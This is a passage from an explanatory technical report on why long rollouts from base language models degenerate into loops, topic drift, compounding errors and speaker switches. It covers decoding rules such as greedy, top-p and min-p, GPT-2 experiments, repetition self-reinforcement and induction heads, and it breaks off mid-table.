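# How long texts from base language models degenerate and lose coherence

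## How a base model writes a long text, and what fidelity means

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its training data is a very large collection of existing documents, such as encyclopedia articles, novels, forum threads and computer code. To write a text, a program gives the network an opening, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Text produced by repeating these steps many times is called a rollout. Short rollouts can pass for human prose, but long ones often decay. They may repeat a line endlessly, drift off the subject, add new mistakes that follow from earlier ones, or seem to change speaker. Researchers call this decay text degeneration.

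The chat assistants that most people use start out as base models, which developers then train further in a stage called post-training. One part of post-training is instruction tuning, which continues the base model's training on instructions paired with appropriate responses (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A base model has had no post-training and continues whatever document it is given.

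### Tokens, log loss and entropy

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model cannot store a probability for every possible text, because there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the lecture notes *N-gram Language Models* (2026) count about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sentences of ten words. The chain rule of probability gets round this by splitting the probability of a text into one factor per token:

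$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". This rule is exact, so a model that always gives the correct probabilities for the next word also gives the correct probability for any whole text.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate a single factor with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all" and adds it to the opening, the model computes a new distribution for the next word, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

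Two averages over such distributions, log loss and entropy, matter for the rest of this report. Log loss measures how well the model predicts human text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, this model's loss is 1.18 bits if the human wrote "all" and 3.64 bits if the human wrote "that". Training lowers the average loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, regardless of what the human wrote. It is the average of the same negative logarithm over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Here it is 1.75 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) interpret this effective number of choices as the average number of plausible next words, and put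 it between 10 and 30 for the best models of their day.

The two averages agree if human writers continue the phrase with the model's probabilities. Suppose instead that they write "all" 70 per cent of the time, "the" 20, "your" 7 and "that" 3. The model's log loss is then 1.45 bits while its entropy is still 1.75, so it is more uncertain than its performance on human text justifies. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call such a model underconfident and describe its rollouts as incoherent. An overconfident model has entropy below its log loss, and its rollouts look repetitive.

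### Choosing the next token

The network supplies only probabilities. A separate decoding rule turns them into a choice. The simplest is greedy decoding, which, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) define it in *Text Generation*, takes the most probable token at every step. Pure sampling draws a token at random from the model's full distribution, so that "that" turns up about 8 times in 100. Temperature lies behind many intermediate settings. The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a tutorial from Machine Learning Mastery gives the formula: divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting the logits into probabilities. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution, a T above 1 flattens it, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy decoding. Applied to the example, the rules give these probabilities:

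| Rule | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| Pure sampling (temperature 1) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.93 |

A further family of rules, among them top-k, top-p and min-p, removes improbable tokens before sampling.

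The decoding rule affects what we can conclude from a bad rollout, because only pure sampling tests the model's probabilities by themselves. Human writers do not always pick the most likely word, so greedy decoding departs from human text even when every probability in the model is correct. If a greedy rollout falls into a loop, the cause may be the rule, the model's probabilities, or both.

### The perfect-sampling baseline

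If a model's next-token probabilities match those of human text after every prefix a person might have written, then its rollouts under pure sampling have exactly the same distribution as human text, at any length. The first token has the same distribution as the first token of human documents. The second token, given the first, also has the human distribution, so by the chain rule the pair does too. The same argument applies to every later token.

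Cao and colleagues give the definitions that turn this into something measurable. Write $p^*$ for the distribution of human text and $\hat p$ for the model. Leaving out the prompt, entropy and log loss at step $t$ are

$$H_t=\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim\hat p}\left[-\log\hat p(\hat Y_t\mid\hat Y_{<t})\right],\qquad L_t=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*}\left[-\log\hat p(Y_t\mid Y_{<t})\right].$$

Both formulas score text with the same model, but the left one uses the model's own rollouts and the right one uses human documents. For a perfect model, the two sources have the same distribution, so $H_t$ equals $L_t$ at every step. Cao and colleagues also found that log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly as a document goes on, so the entropy of a faithful rollout should not rise. Separate studies have examined whether it does in actual models.

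The same reasoning applies to anything one can count in a text. A perfect model would repeat sentences and leave its subject as often as people do. Its characters (the speakers, narrators and agents a text depicts) would change only as often as they do in human documents.

A faithful model's entropy must match its log loss, but a model can meet this condition and still write nonsense. Braverman and colleagues point out that a unigram model, which ignores context and draws each word according to its overall frequency, shows no growth in entropy, even though its output is a jumble.

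The context window sets another limit. It is the number of preceding tokens that the network can take into account at once, which Jurafsky and Martin put at thousands or tens of thousands. Once a rollout outgrows the window, the model predicts without the earliest tokens. Even a model that predicts perfectly from the tokens in its window can then write pages that each read like human work but don't fit together. If the first page of a novel makes the heroine an only child and that page has left the window, the model may later give her a brother, unless a passage still in the window repeats the fact. So the guarantee for the whole text holds only while the text fits in the window.

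Actual models are also imperfect, and small errors in prediction can lead to large errors in generation. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* gives an artificial example. Suppose we add a token that never occurs in human text to a good model's vocabulary, give it a probability of 1 per cent at every step, and shrink the other probabilities to make room. The log loss rises by only about 0.015 bits per token, but a rollout of 1,000 tokens contains the stray token with probability 0.99996. The model could then repeat that token forever without affecting its log loss, because log loss is measured on human text, where the token never appears.

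A second case in the same post requires almost no rise in log loss. Suppose every document opens with a 30-token cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint, of the 30 random tokens that follow. Checking that the two halves match is easy, but producing a matching pair one token at a time is practically impossible for a next-token predictor. Nearly every rollout would therefore fail the check within 60 tokens, while every human document would pass. A model that made the check could then behave in any way on its own text without hurting its predictions on human documents.

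Braverman and colleagues bound how much a model's rollouts can differ from human text. The bound depends on ε, the model's excess log loss per token, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach. Over a text of T tokens, the probability of any given event (say, that some sentence occurs three times) can differ between rollouts and human text by at most √(2Tε). With ε at 0.001, in natural-logarithm units, the bound reaches 1 at 500 tokens and rules out nothing, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Keeping the same bound over a text ten times as long requires an excess loss one tenth as large. The corresponding bound on the entropy gap per token grows roughly with the square root of length. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to the total entropy over a whole text, for which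 the bound grows faster.

This bound describes the worst case, and actual models may stay far below it. We also can't calculate ε from a benchmark score, because the lowest possible log loss on human text is unknown. But the bound does explain why we can't infer from a good next-token prediction score how a model will behave 5,000 tokens into its own writing.

### Loss of fidelity and its four common forms

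Fidelity is how closely a rollout matches, at each position, the distribution of the human text it continues. Loss of fidelity is any departure from the perfect-sampling baseline. It is a property of many rollouts together, because a person might have written almost any single odd passage. The comparison also depends on the kind of document. Speakers alternate every few lines in an interview but may never change in a chapter of memoir, and a newspaper page changes subject by design. A change of subject or speaker counts as a failure only if such changes come more often, earlier or in other places than in human documents with the same opening.

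Four kinds of failure recur in the research. The examples below are invented, and all continue from the sentence "My grandfather kept the lighthouse at Carrow Point for thirty years."

A loop is the same sequence of tokens again and again:

> He climbed the stairs each night to trim the lamp. He climbed the stairs each night to trim the lamp. He climbed the stairs each night to trim the lamp. He climbed the stairs

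People repeat themselves in refrains, prayers and legal forms, but seldom like this in a family memoir. Once the loop is under way, the model gives the next repetition a very high probability, and the entropy of its predictions falls towards zero.

Topic drift is harder to catch, because every step looks reasonable:

> The lamp burned paraffin, which came over by boat. Paraffin was dear after the war, and so was coal. The coal trade employed many thousands of men, most of them in unions. Union rules on subscriptions varied by district.

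Each sentence follows from the one before, but none returns to the grandfather. A measure computed one token at a time, such as entropy, may show nothing unusual.

Compounding error starts from a slip that the later text takes as given:

> He was born in 1902 and took up the post in 1891. Because he had started work eleven years before he was born, the Board listed him as his own predecessor and paid him two pensions. The second pension went to the other grandfather.

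The wrong date is one error, and the rest is a sensible continuation of a text that contains it. This makes the case hard to classify, because a model with perfect fidelity would continue from a mistake as human authors do, and only some of them would correct it. A model loses fidelity when it makes the slip too often or builds on it where people would have noticed. The underlying problem, which researchers call exposure bias, is that the model is trained on prefixes written by people but has to continue its own text in a rollout.

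The last specimen changes speaker:

> He taught me to read the weather from the colour of the water. Thank you for posting this, my family were keepers too! Does anyone know if the cottage takes bookings in August?

A base model may write one sentence of a memoir and then switch to the reader comments beneath it. Web pages constantly move from a text to its comments, so a model that has learned from them should sometimes do the same. The switch is a nuisance for someone who wanted the memoir, but that doesn't make it unfaithful to the training data.

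### Whether long rollouts stay faithful

Researchers disagree about how close actual models come to the baseline over long texts. One side sees a language model as a rule that takes a text from each state to the next, as the laws of physics do for a physical system, for as long as anyone runs it. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* quotes the essay it criticises, which takes this view and says that training for prediction pushes models "to propagate simulations whose dynamical evolution is indistinguishable from that of training samples". On this view, a long rollout is the natural use of a base model, and the characters in the rollout develop and interact as people in documents do.

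The critique accepts that a model with the lowest possible loss would behave this way, but denies that anyone will have such a model. It says that in existing models "the divergence between generation and prediction over long sequences is blatant", and cites the repetitive traps they fall into even under pure sampling. It predicts, without much confidence, that rollouts beyond a few thousand tokens will remain easy to tell from human text for the foreseeable future. It also expresses doubt about whether the repetitive traps show what they seem to show.

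The two sides therefore agree about the limit but disagree about how models approach it. If falling log loss keeps producing longer stretches of faithful text, the first picture describes each generation of models better than the last, even if it fits no model perfectly. If errors compound at much the same rate in large models as in small ones, the picture is misleading at the very lengths where its claims are strongest. Evidence for either view has to come from rollouts that nobody has steered, because a person who generates several continuations and keeps the best one at each turn can hold a story together for a very long time by filtering out the failures in question.

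## GPT-2 under different decoding rules

Research on these failures began with an experiment on GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the Large version, which has 762 million parameters and which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. They took the opening paragraphs of documents held out from training, cut them to at most 40 tokens, and generated 5,000 continuations under each of several decoding rules. The failures were already severe in these continuations, even though each one ended at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), or earlier if the model produced an end-of-document token.

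### The rules and their scores

A third rule, after greedy decoding and pure sampling, is beam search, which looks for a continuation that is probable as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say 16. At each step it extends every one of them by every possible next token, calculates the total probability of each result, and keeps the 16 most probable. At the end it returns the most probable of these. This wider search can find texts that greedy decoding misses. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best successor has 0.4, the pair has a probability of 0.24. Another first token with a probability of 0.4 and a successor with 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding never considers that pair because it has already chosen the other first token.

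Top-k and top-p sampling draw at random from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws one. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, adds tokens to the list from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p, for example 0.95, then rescales and draws in the same way. The length of the top-p list changes from step to step, usually between one token and a thousand. A fixed k excludes suitable words where hundreds would fit and includes unsuitable ones where only one or two would.

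The researchers scored the texts in several ways, three of which appear below. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token, which expresses the loss as an effective number of choices. The researchers calculated it from GPT-2's probabilities for both its own text and the human originals. A passage counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. For the third score, HUSE, annotators rated how typical 200 passages per decoding rule looked, with 20 ratings for each passage. A classifier then tried to tell human passages from generated ones, using only these ratings and the probability that GPT-2 gave each passage. A higher score means the two are harder to tell apart.

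| Source of text | Perplexity | Loops (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
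| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop nearly three times out of four. Beam search looped less often, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduce loops largely by producing shorter texts. At a width of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt. Given a prompt about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search reached the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated that name to the end of the text.

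Pure sampling on the same prompt turned the unicorns into "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." The samples looped no more often than human text but had nearly twice its perplexity. A model's average log loss on its own pure samples is its entropy, so the perplexities in the table amount to about 4.5 bits of entropy per step, against 3.6 bits of log loss on human text. GPT-2 was therefore underconfident, in the sense of Cao and colleagues, within its first 200 tokens.

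Pure sampling leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so the incoherence of those samples was a fault in GPT-2's predictions. The loops depended on the decoding rule, at least within the 200 tokens tested. Critics of the simulator picture report that text gets stuck in loops even under pure sampling. The 2019 figures show no excess of loops there, but the test couldn't detect any that start after 200 tokens.

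Top-p got the best HUSE score, but top-k with k at 640 came close. Top-k did badly at the commonly used k of 40, which suggests that the setting mattered at least as much as the choice between the two rules. Both rules scored near zero before an adjustment. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, and human passages usually contain some of those tokens, so the classifier could recognise human text by that alone. Holtzman and colleagues therefore generated the text for this test from a mixture of the truncated distribution and the full one, which gave the full one a weight of 0.1.

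### Likely text and typical text

Searching for the most probable text can produce unnatural results, even though training raises the probability of human text, because the most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. Suppose that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.6, and that we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6<sup>100</sup>, or about 6.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> such sequences. Exactly 60 heads therefore come up about 8 per cent of the time, and between 50 and 70 heads about 97 per cent of the time.

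If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a typical sequence of tosses has a surprisal of about 0.97 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy. The all-heads sequence is more probable, with a surprisal of only 0.74 bits per toss. Even with a perfect model of the coin, greedy decoding would print "heads" forever. Human text differs from beam search output in the same way that typical tosses differ from the all-heads sequence. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave human text a much lower average probability per token, with frequent dips at informative words, while beam search output stayed highly probable throughout. A better search wouldn't fix this, because it would find even more probable text, which would be even less like human writing.

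Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap is an intrinsic property of human language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people avoid stating the obvious, and infer that larger models trained one word at a time are unlikely to solve the problem. The coin example shows that the gap needs no such explanation, because it arises whenever a source makes many uncertain choices. Grice's point may still help explain where in a sentence people become unpredictable.

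Unlike coin flips, a language model's predictions depend on what it has already written, and each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Greedy decoding makes a loop likely to start, and this feedback helps keep it going.

### Min-p and locally typical sampling

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, a later rule for truncating the distribution, which ties the cutoff to the probability of the most likely token. The program multiplies that probability by a setting such as 0.1, drops every token whose probability is below the result, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next token from them. The cutoff is therefore higher when the model is confident and lower when many tokens are about equally likely.

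Suppose that a model is choosing among these six words to follow "The lamp burned". With top-p at 0.9, the last two words drop out because the first four have a total probability above 0.9 (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.13 + 0.08 = 0.91). With min-p at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so only "Tuesday" drops out.

| | all | brightly | low | steadily | paraffin | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
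| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, setting 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |

Min-p looks better here, but I chose the numbers to make the rules differ, and other numbers would favour top-p.

Locally typical sampling, developed by Clara Meister and colleagues, applies the lesson of the coin at each step. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) describe the procedure in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. The program computes the entropy of the distribution, here 2.03 bits, and the negative log probability of each word. It ranks the words by how close their negative log probability is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen p. "Brightly" ranks first at 2.32 bits, followed by "low" at 2.94 and "all" at 1.00. With p at 0.9, the rule keeps the same four words as top-p. With p at 0.3, it keeps only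 "brightly" and "low" and drops "all", the most probable word, which no setting of top-k, top-p or min-p can do.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence of pure samples on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together too probable. Hewitt and colleagues trace this tail to the training objective. The log loss on a single token grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. A model that rules out a word pays an enormous price if a human writer then uses it. Unless the model knows exactly which words are impossible, the safe course is to leave a little probability on all of them. Statisticians call this smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues write the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

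$$P_\theta=\lambda P^*+(1-\lambda)Q$$

Here $P^*$ is the distribution of human text, $Q$ is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is near 1. Truncation is meant to keep the words that are possible under $P^*$ and discard those that have probability only because of $Q$.

Smoothing is sensible for prediction but harms generation, and the harm grows with length. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a word that no person would have written, 18 per cent of rollouts contain such a word by token 200 and 63 per cent by token 1,000. The word then becomes part of the context. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in its training data. Without smoothing, its text is locally coherent. After smoothing with a uniform distribution, the text turns to nonsense as soon as the model draws an unseen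 word, because the new context never occurred in training and the model has only the uniform distribution to predict from. Neural networks generalise far better to unfamiliar contexts, so the example is an extreme case.

On this view, top-p wrongly excludes words when the model is confident. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other next word. But smoothing is spread over 50,000 words, so it is very unlikely to explain why a word has a probability of 0.03. Min-p at 0.1 would also allow only "Trump", since its cutoff would be 0.096 and the other words have a combined probability of only 0.04. A rule that allows only one word can also trap the model in a loop, if that word continues the loop.

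Hewitt and colleagues propose their own cutoff rule, eta-sampling. It drops a word only if its probability is below both a small constant ε, such as 0.0009, and √ε · e<sup>−h</sup>, where h is the entropy in natural-logarithm units. The second condition keeps words from being dropped just because the distribution is flat. If 10,000 words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0001, which is below 0.0009 but above the entropy-based cutoff of 0.000003, so all of them are kept.

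Hewitt and colleagues tested eta-sampling on longer texts than the 2019 experiment used. Evaluators saw the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of two versions of it, each at least 900 tokens long, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. In the larger of two studies, they preferred eta-sampling 159 times (53 per cent) and top-p 118 times (40 per cent). On MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a human one, truncating at all made much more difference than the choice of truncation rule. For the largest GPT-2, top-p, locally typical sampling and Hewitt and colleagues' two rules all scored between 0.939 and 0.944, against 0.882 for pure sampling.

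Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a guarantee without assuming that the smoothing is uniform. Suppose that the model never underestimates the log probability of any token by more than δ. Then every token j has $\hat p_j\ge e^{-\delta}p^*_j$. Take a token i that no person would write, so that $p^*_i=0$. The true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total, which leaves

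$$\hat p_i\le 1-e^{-\delta}.$$

A cutoff at or above this value removes every impossible token. The proof shows that truncation can work, but its guarantee is of little use at realistic settings. A cutoff of 0.0009 is guaranteed to work only if the model gives every token at least 99.91 per cent of its true probability. If the model may give a token only half its true probability, the cutoff has to be at least 0.5. These requirements are strict because the proof covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability falls on a single impossible token. Under the near-uniform smoothing of Hewitt and colleagues, even a fifth of the total probability spread over 50,000 tokens gives each only about 0.000004. The success of small cutoffs in practice therefore seems to depend on errors being spread over many tokens.

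A model may give a bad token a higher probability than a good one, and no cutoff can then drop the bad token and keep the good one. Finlayson and colleagues identify the softmax bottleneck as a possible cause. A network computes its probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. Their experimental method uses the network's output weights to identify tokens whose probability may result from this limit. In pilot studies, the method beat ordinary cutoffs, but only in settings close to greedy decoding.

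All these rules also remove words that people do use. If the permitted lists cover exactly 95 per cent of human choices at each step, only about one in 28,000 human passages of 200 tokens would stay within them. Individual passages of truncated text can look more human even though the model can no longer produce large parts of human writing, which raises its log loss on human text.

### The dispute over min-p

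*Turning Up the Heat* claimed that min-p produces better and more diverse text than older rules, especially at high temperatures. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. That June, in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the paper's evidence and rejected its claim.

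In the original human evaluation, participants rated text for quality and diversity at temperatures 1, 2 and 3. The paper compared min-p with top-p but left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, which made up a third of those collected. It also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, even though one of them, a top-p of 0.1, is close to greedy decoding. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the high-diversity setting, one for each combination of temperature, measure and alternative to min-p. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of them, and in 1 after correcting for the number of tests. The original researchers then ran a new study that used a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Min-p led in some conditions at temperatures 2 and 3, but all the rules scored lower in those conditions than in the others.

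Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models and 31 temperatures. When they allowed the same number of settings for each rule, min-p did no better than the others. In a second run with a different prompt format, it did better than the others on 2 of 12 models.

This is good evidence that min-p has no general advantage at ordinary temperatures, and weaker evidence that all the rules are equivalent, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest but say needs more research. Answers to school mathematics problems are short and have one correct result, so they are a poor test of whether prose stays coherent for thousands of tokens. The new human study is a better test, and it gives no reason to prefer min-p either.

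### Greedy decoding after GPT-2

Larger models get stuck in loops less often under greedy decoding, but they still do. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. In greedy text from the OPT family of base models, this share fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off, and was still high at 66 billion. It was 48 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, compared with about 10 per cent in a training set the researchers built from Wikipedia text. Cao and colleagues observe that people also still use truncation when sampling, about as much with large models as with small ones.

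Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, shows that greedy decoding (temperature 0) still causes problems in newer systems. The study tested 35 openly available models on questions about documents supplied in the prompt. These were post-trained models, not base models, and several have "Instruct" in their names. The prompts were about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, and Roig ran every configuration eight times at each of four temperatures. Roig counted an answer as endless generation if it reached the maximum output length.

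At 32,000 tokens most models had almost none. The rates below come from the models with the largest effects:

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Endless answers at temperature 0 (%) | At temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 0.14 |
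| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 0.05 |

For 8 of the 10 models that Roig lists, the rate of answers that never end fell with every rise in temperature. Temperature 0 still gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of the combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, usually by a small margin. Users who choose temperature 0 for accuracy may therefore get more endless answers.

Roig explains the pattern much as one would explain the GPT-2 result, saying that greedy decoding can't escape a repetition once it becomes the most probable continuation, while random draws sometimes break it. Roig didn't test that explanation directly, but inferred loops from answers that ran out of space, which could include answers that were merely very long. Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and nobody has yet replicated the results independently. The study's lengths also refer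 to the text the models read, whereas the length of a rollout refers to the text a model writes. Qwen3 4B still failed to finish 8 per cent of its answers at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't be the whole cause for that model.

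## Repeated sentences and why loops strengthen themselves

People seldom write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, it happens about 0.02 per cent of the time. But a model trained on those articles often repeats one sentence over and over under greedy decoding. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how each copy of a sentence changes the probability of the next copy.

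### Measuring the next copy

Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times and fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikitext-103. For the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

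Write $p_{n,l}$ for the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token in its $n$-th repetition, where $n=0$ is the original. The researchers computed three measures for each repetition and averaged them over the sentences:

- Average token probability (TP) is the mean of $p_{n,l}$ over all the tokens in the sentence.
- The rate of increased probability (IP) is the share of tokens for which $p_{n,l}$ is higher than $p_{0,l}$.
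- The winner rate (WR) is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

Suppose the three words have probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 in the original sentence and 0.04, 0.30 and 0.60 in the first repetition. TP rises from 0.03 to 0.31, and IP is two thirds. If only "oranges" is now the top choice, WR is one third.

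After a single repetition, IP was above 90 per cent for all three kinds of sentence, even those made of random words. All three measures then rose with further copies and levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that the model already found probable. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so readily. Random sampling tends to produce less probable sentences, and it can also break out of a repeated sentence at any word.

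Newer models show the same effect, but only where the pattern continues. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) filled prompts with up to 30 copies of a noun. In the three models tested for this, the probability of another copy rose and levelled off at about 20 copies. Wang also added the start of a new sentence after the copies and measured the noun's probability there. In all 13 models, this probability typically peaked and then fell as the number of copies grew. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average probability fell from 0.22 after three copies to 0.07 after thirty.

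A loop can also build up from a single word. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines two models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's speech, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In one of the two models, the word that later dominated a loop was already growing more frequent before the loop began.

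### Reinforcement in an accurate predictor

The probability of another repetition can rise with each copy even when a model's predictions are correct. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is a litany or a page of spam, in which each sentence is followed by a copy of itself 90 per cent of the time. In all other documents, this happens once in 10,000 sentences. An ideal predictor gives the first repetition a probability of 0.02 per cent, which is about the rate of such repetitions in Wikitext-103. After that repetition, the odds that the document is repetitive are nearly even, and the probability of another copy is 43 per cent. After the next copy, it rises to 90 per cent.

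An ideal model would therefore show self-reinforcement too, but under pure sampling it would start loops only as often as people do. A model departs from human text if it gives the early copies too much probability, or if its probabilities rise faster than human documents justify. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their curves with human documents that contain the same number of copies, so we can't tell how much of the rise is excessive.

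### Induction heads

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut, which is to copy the word that followed the same context earlier in the text. Researchers have found a mechanism that does this inside transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer contains many attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and carries information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current one.

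*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that draws on work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, describes how two kinds of head combine into a copying circuit. Take the text "The lamp burned low. The lamp":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head carries information from each token to the one after it. The position of "burned" now holds a record that "lamp" came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "lamp" gives most of its weight to the earlier position whose record matches the current token, which is the position of "burned".
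3. The induction head carries "burned" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit works for words that have never appeared together in training, because it depends only on the match. This makes it useful for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists several surnames with invented code numbers and then repeats one of the surnames, copying what followed that surname the first time gives the right number. In small models that consist only of attention heads, removing the induction heads damages in-context learning. Induction heads also form abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. In larger models, the mechanism is more complex.

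The same three steps produce a loop if the model copies from its own output. Once a rollout has repeated the first few words of an earlier sentence, the circuit favours the rest of that sentence, then whatever followed it. Each copy adds another match. Matching alone doesn't separate a code number that the text needs from a sentence that it has already used. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which loops occur when the contributions of induction heads to the output overwhelm those of other heads.

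### Natural and induced loops in Pythia

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether loops that arise by themselves depend on the same attention heads as loops that a prompt induces. They used Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. In the main experiment, they gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from the Pile and had it continue each one by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. The text fell into a loop of more than one token in 82 per cent of cases. With sets of 1,000 openings, the rate was 99 per cent for the 70-million-parameter model and 83 per cent for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

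The researchers kept the openings that led to loops as natural prompts, extending them where necessary to the point where the loop began. For each one, they also built an induced prompt by writing the looping sequence twice with nothing before it. Every induced prompt led to a loop. Because the two prompts in a pair produce the same output, differences inside the network must come from the text that precedes that output.

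The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start in natural loops, while in induced loops the probability began low and climbed steeply over the first copies. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. The researchers chose the natural prompts because greedy decoding had continued them with those same tokens, whereas no earlier context makes the first copy in an induced prompt likely.

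To see what each head contributed, Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map that translates a head's output into predictions about the next token. They then compared the token that would continue the loop with the likeliest token that would break it. Four heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model stood out:

| Head | Natural loops | Induced loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades | Favours the loop strongly throughout |
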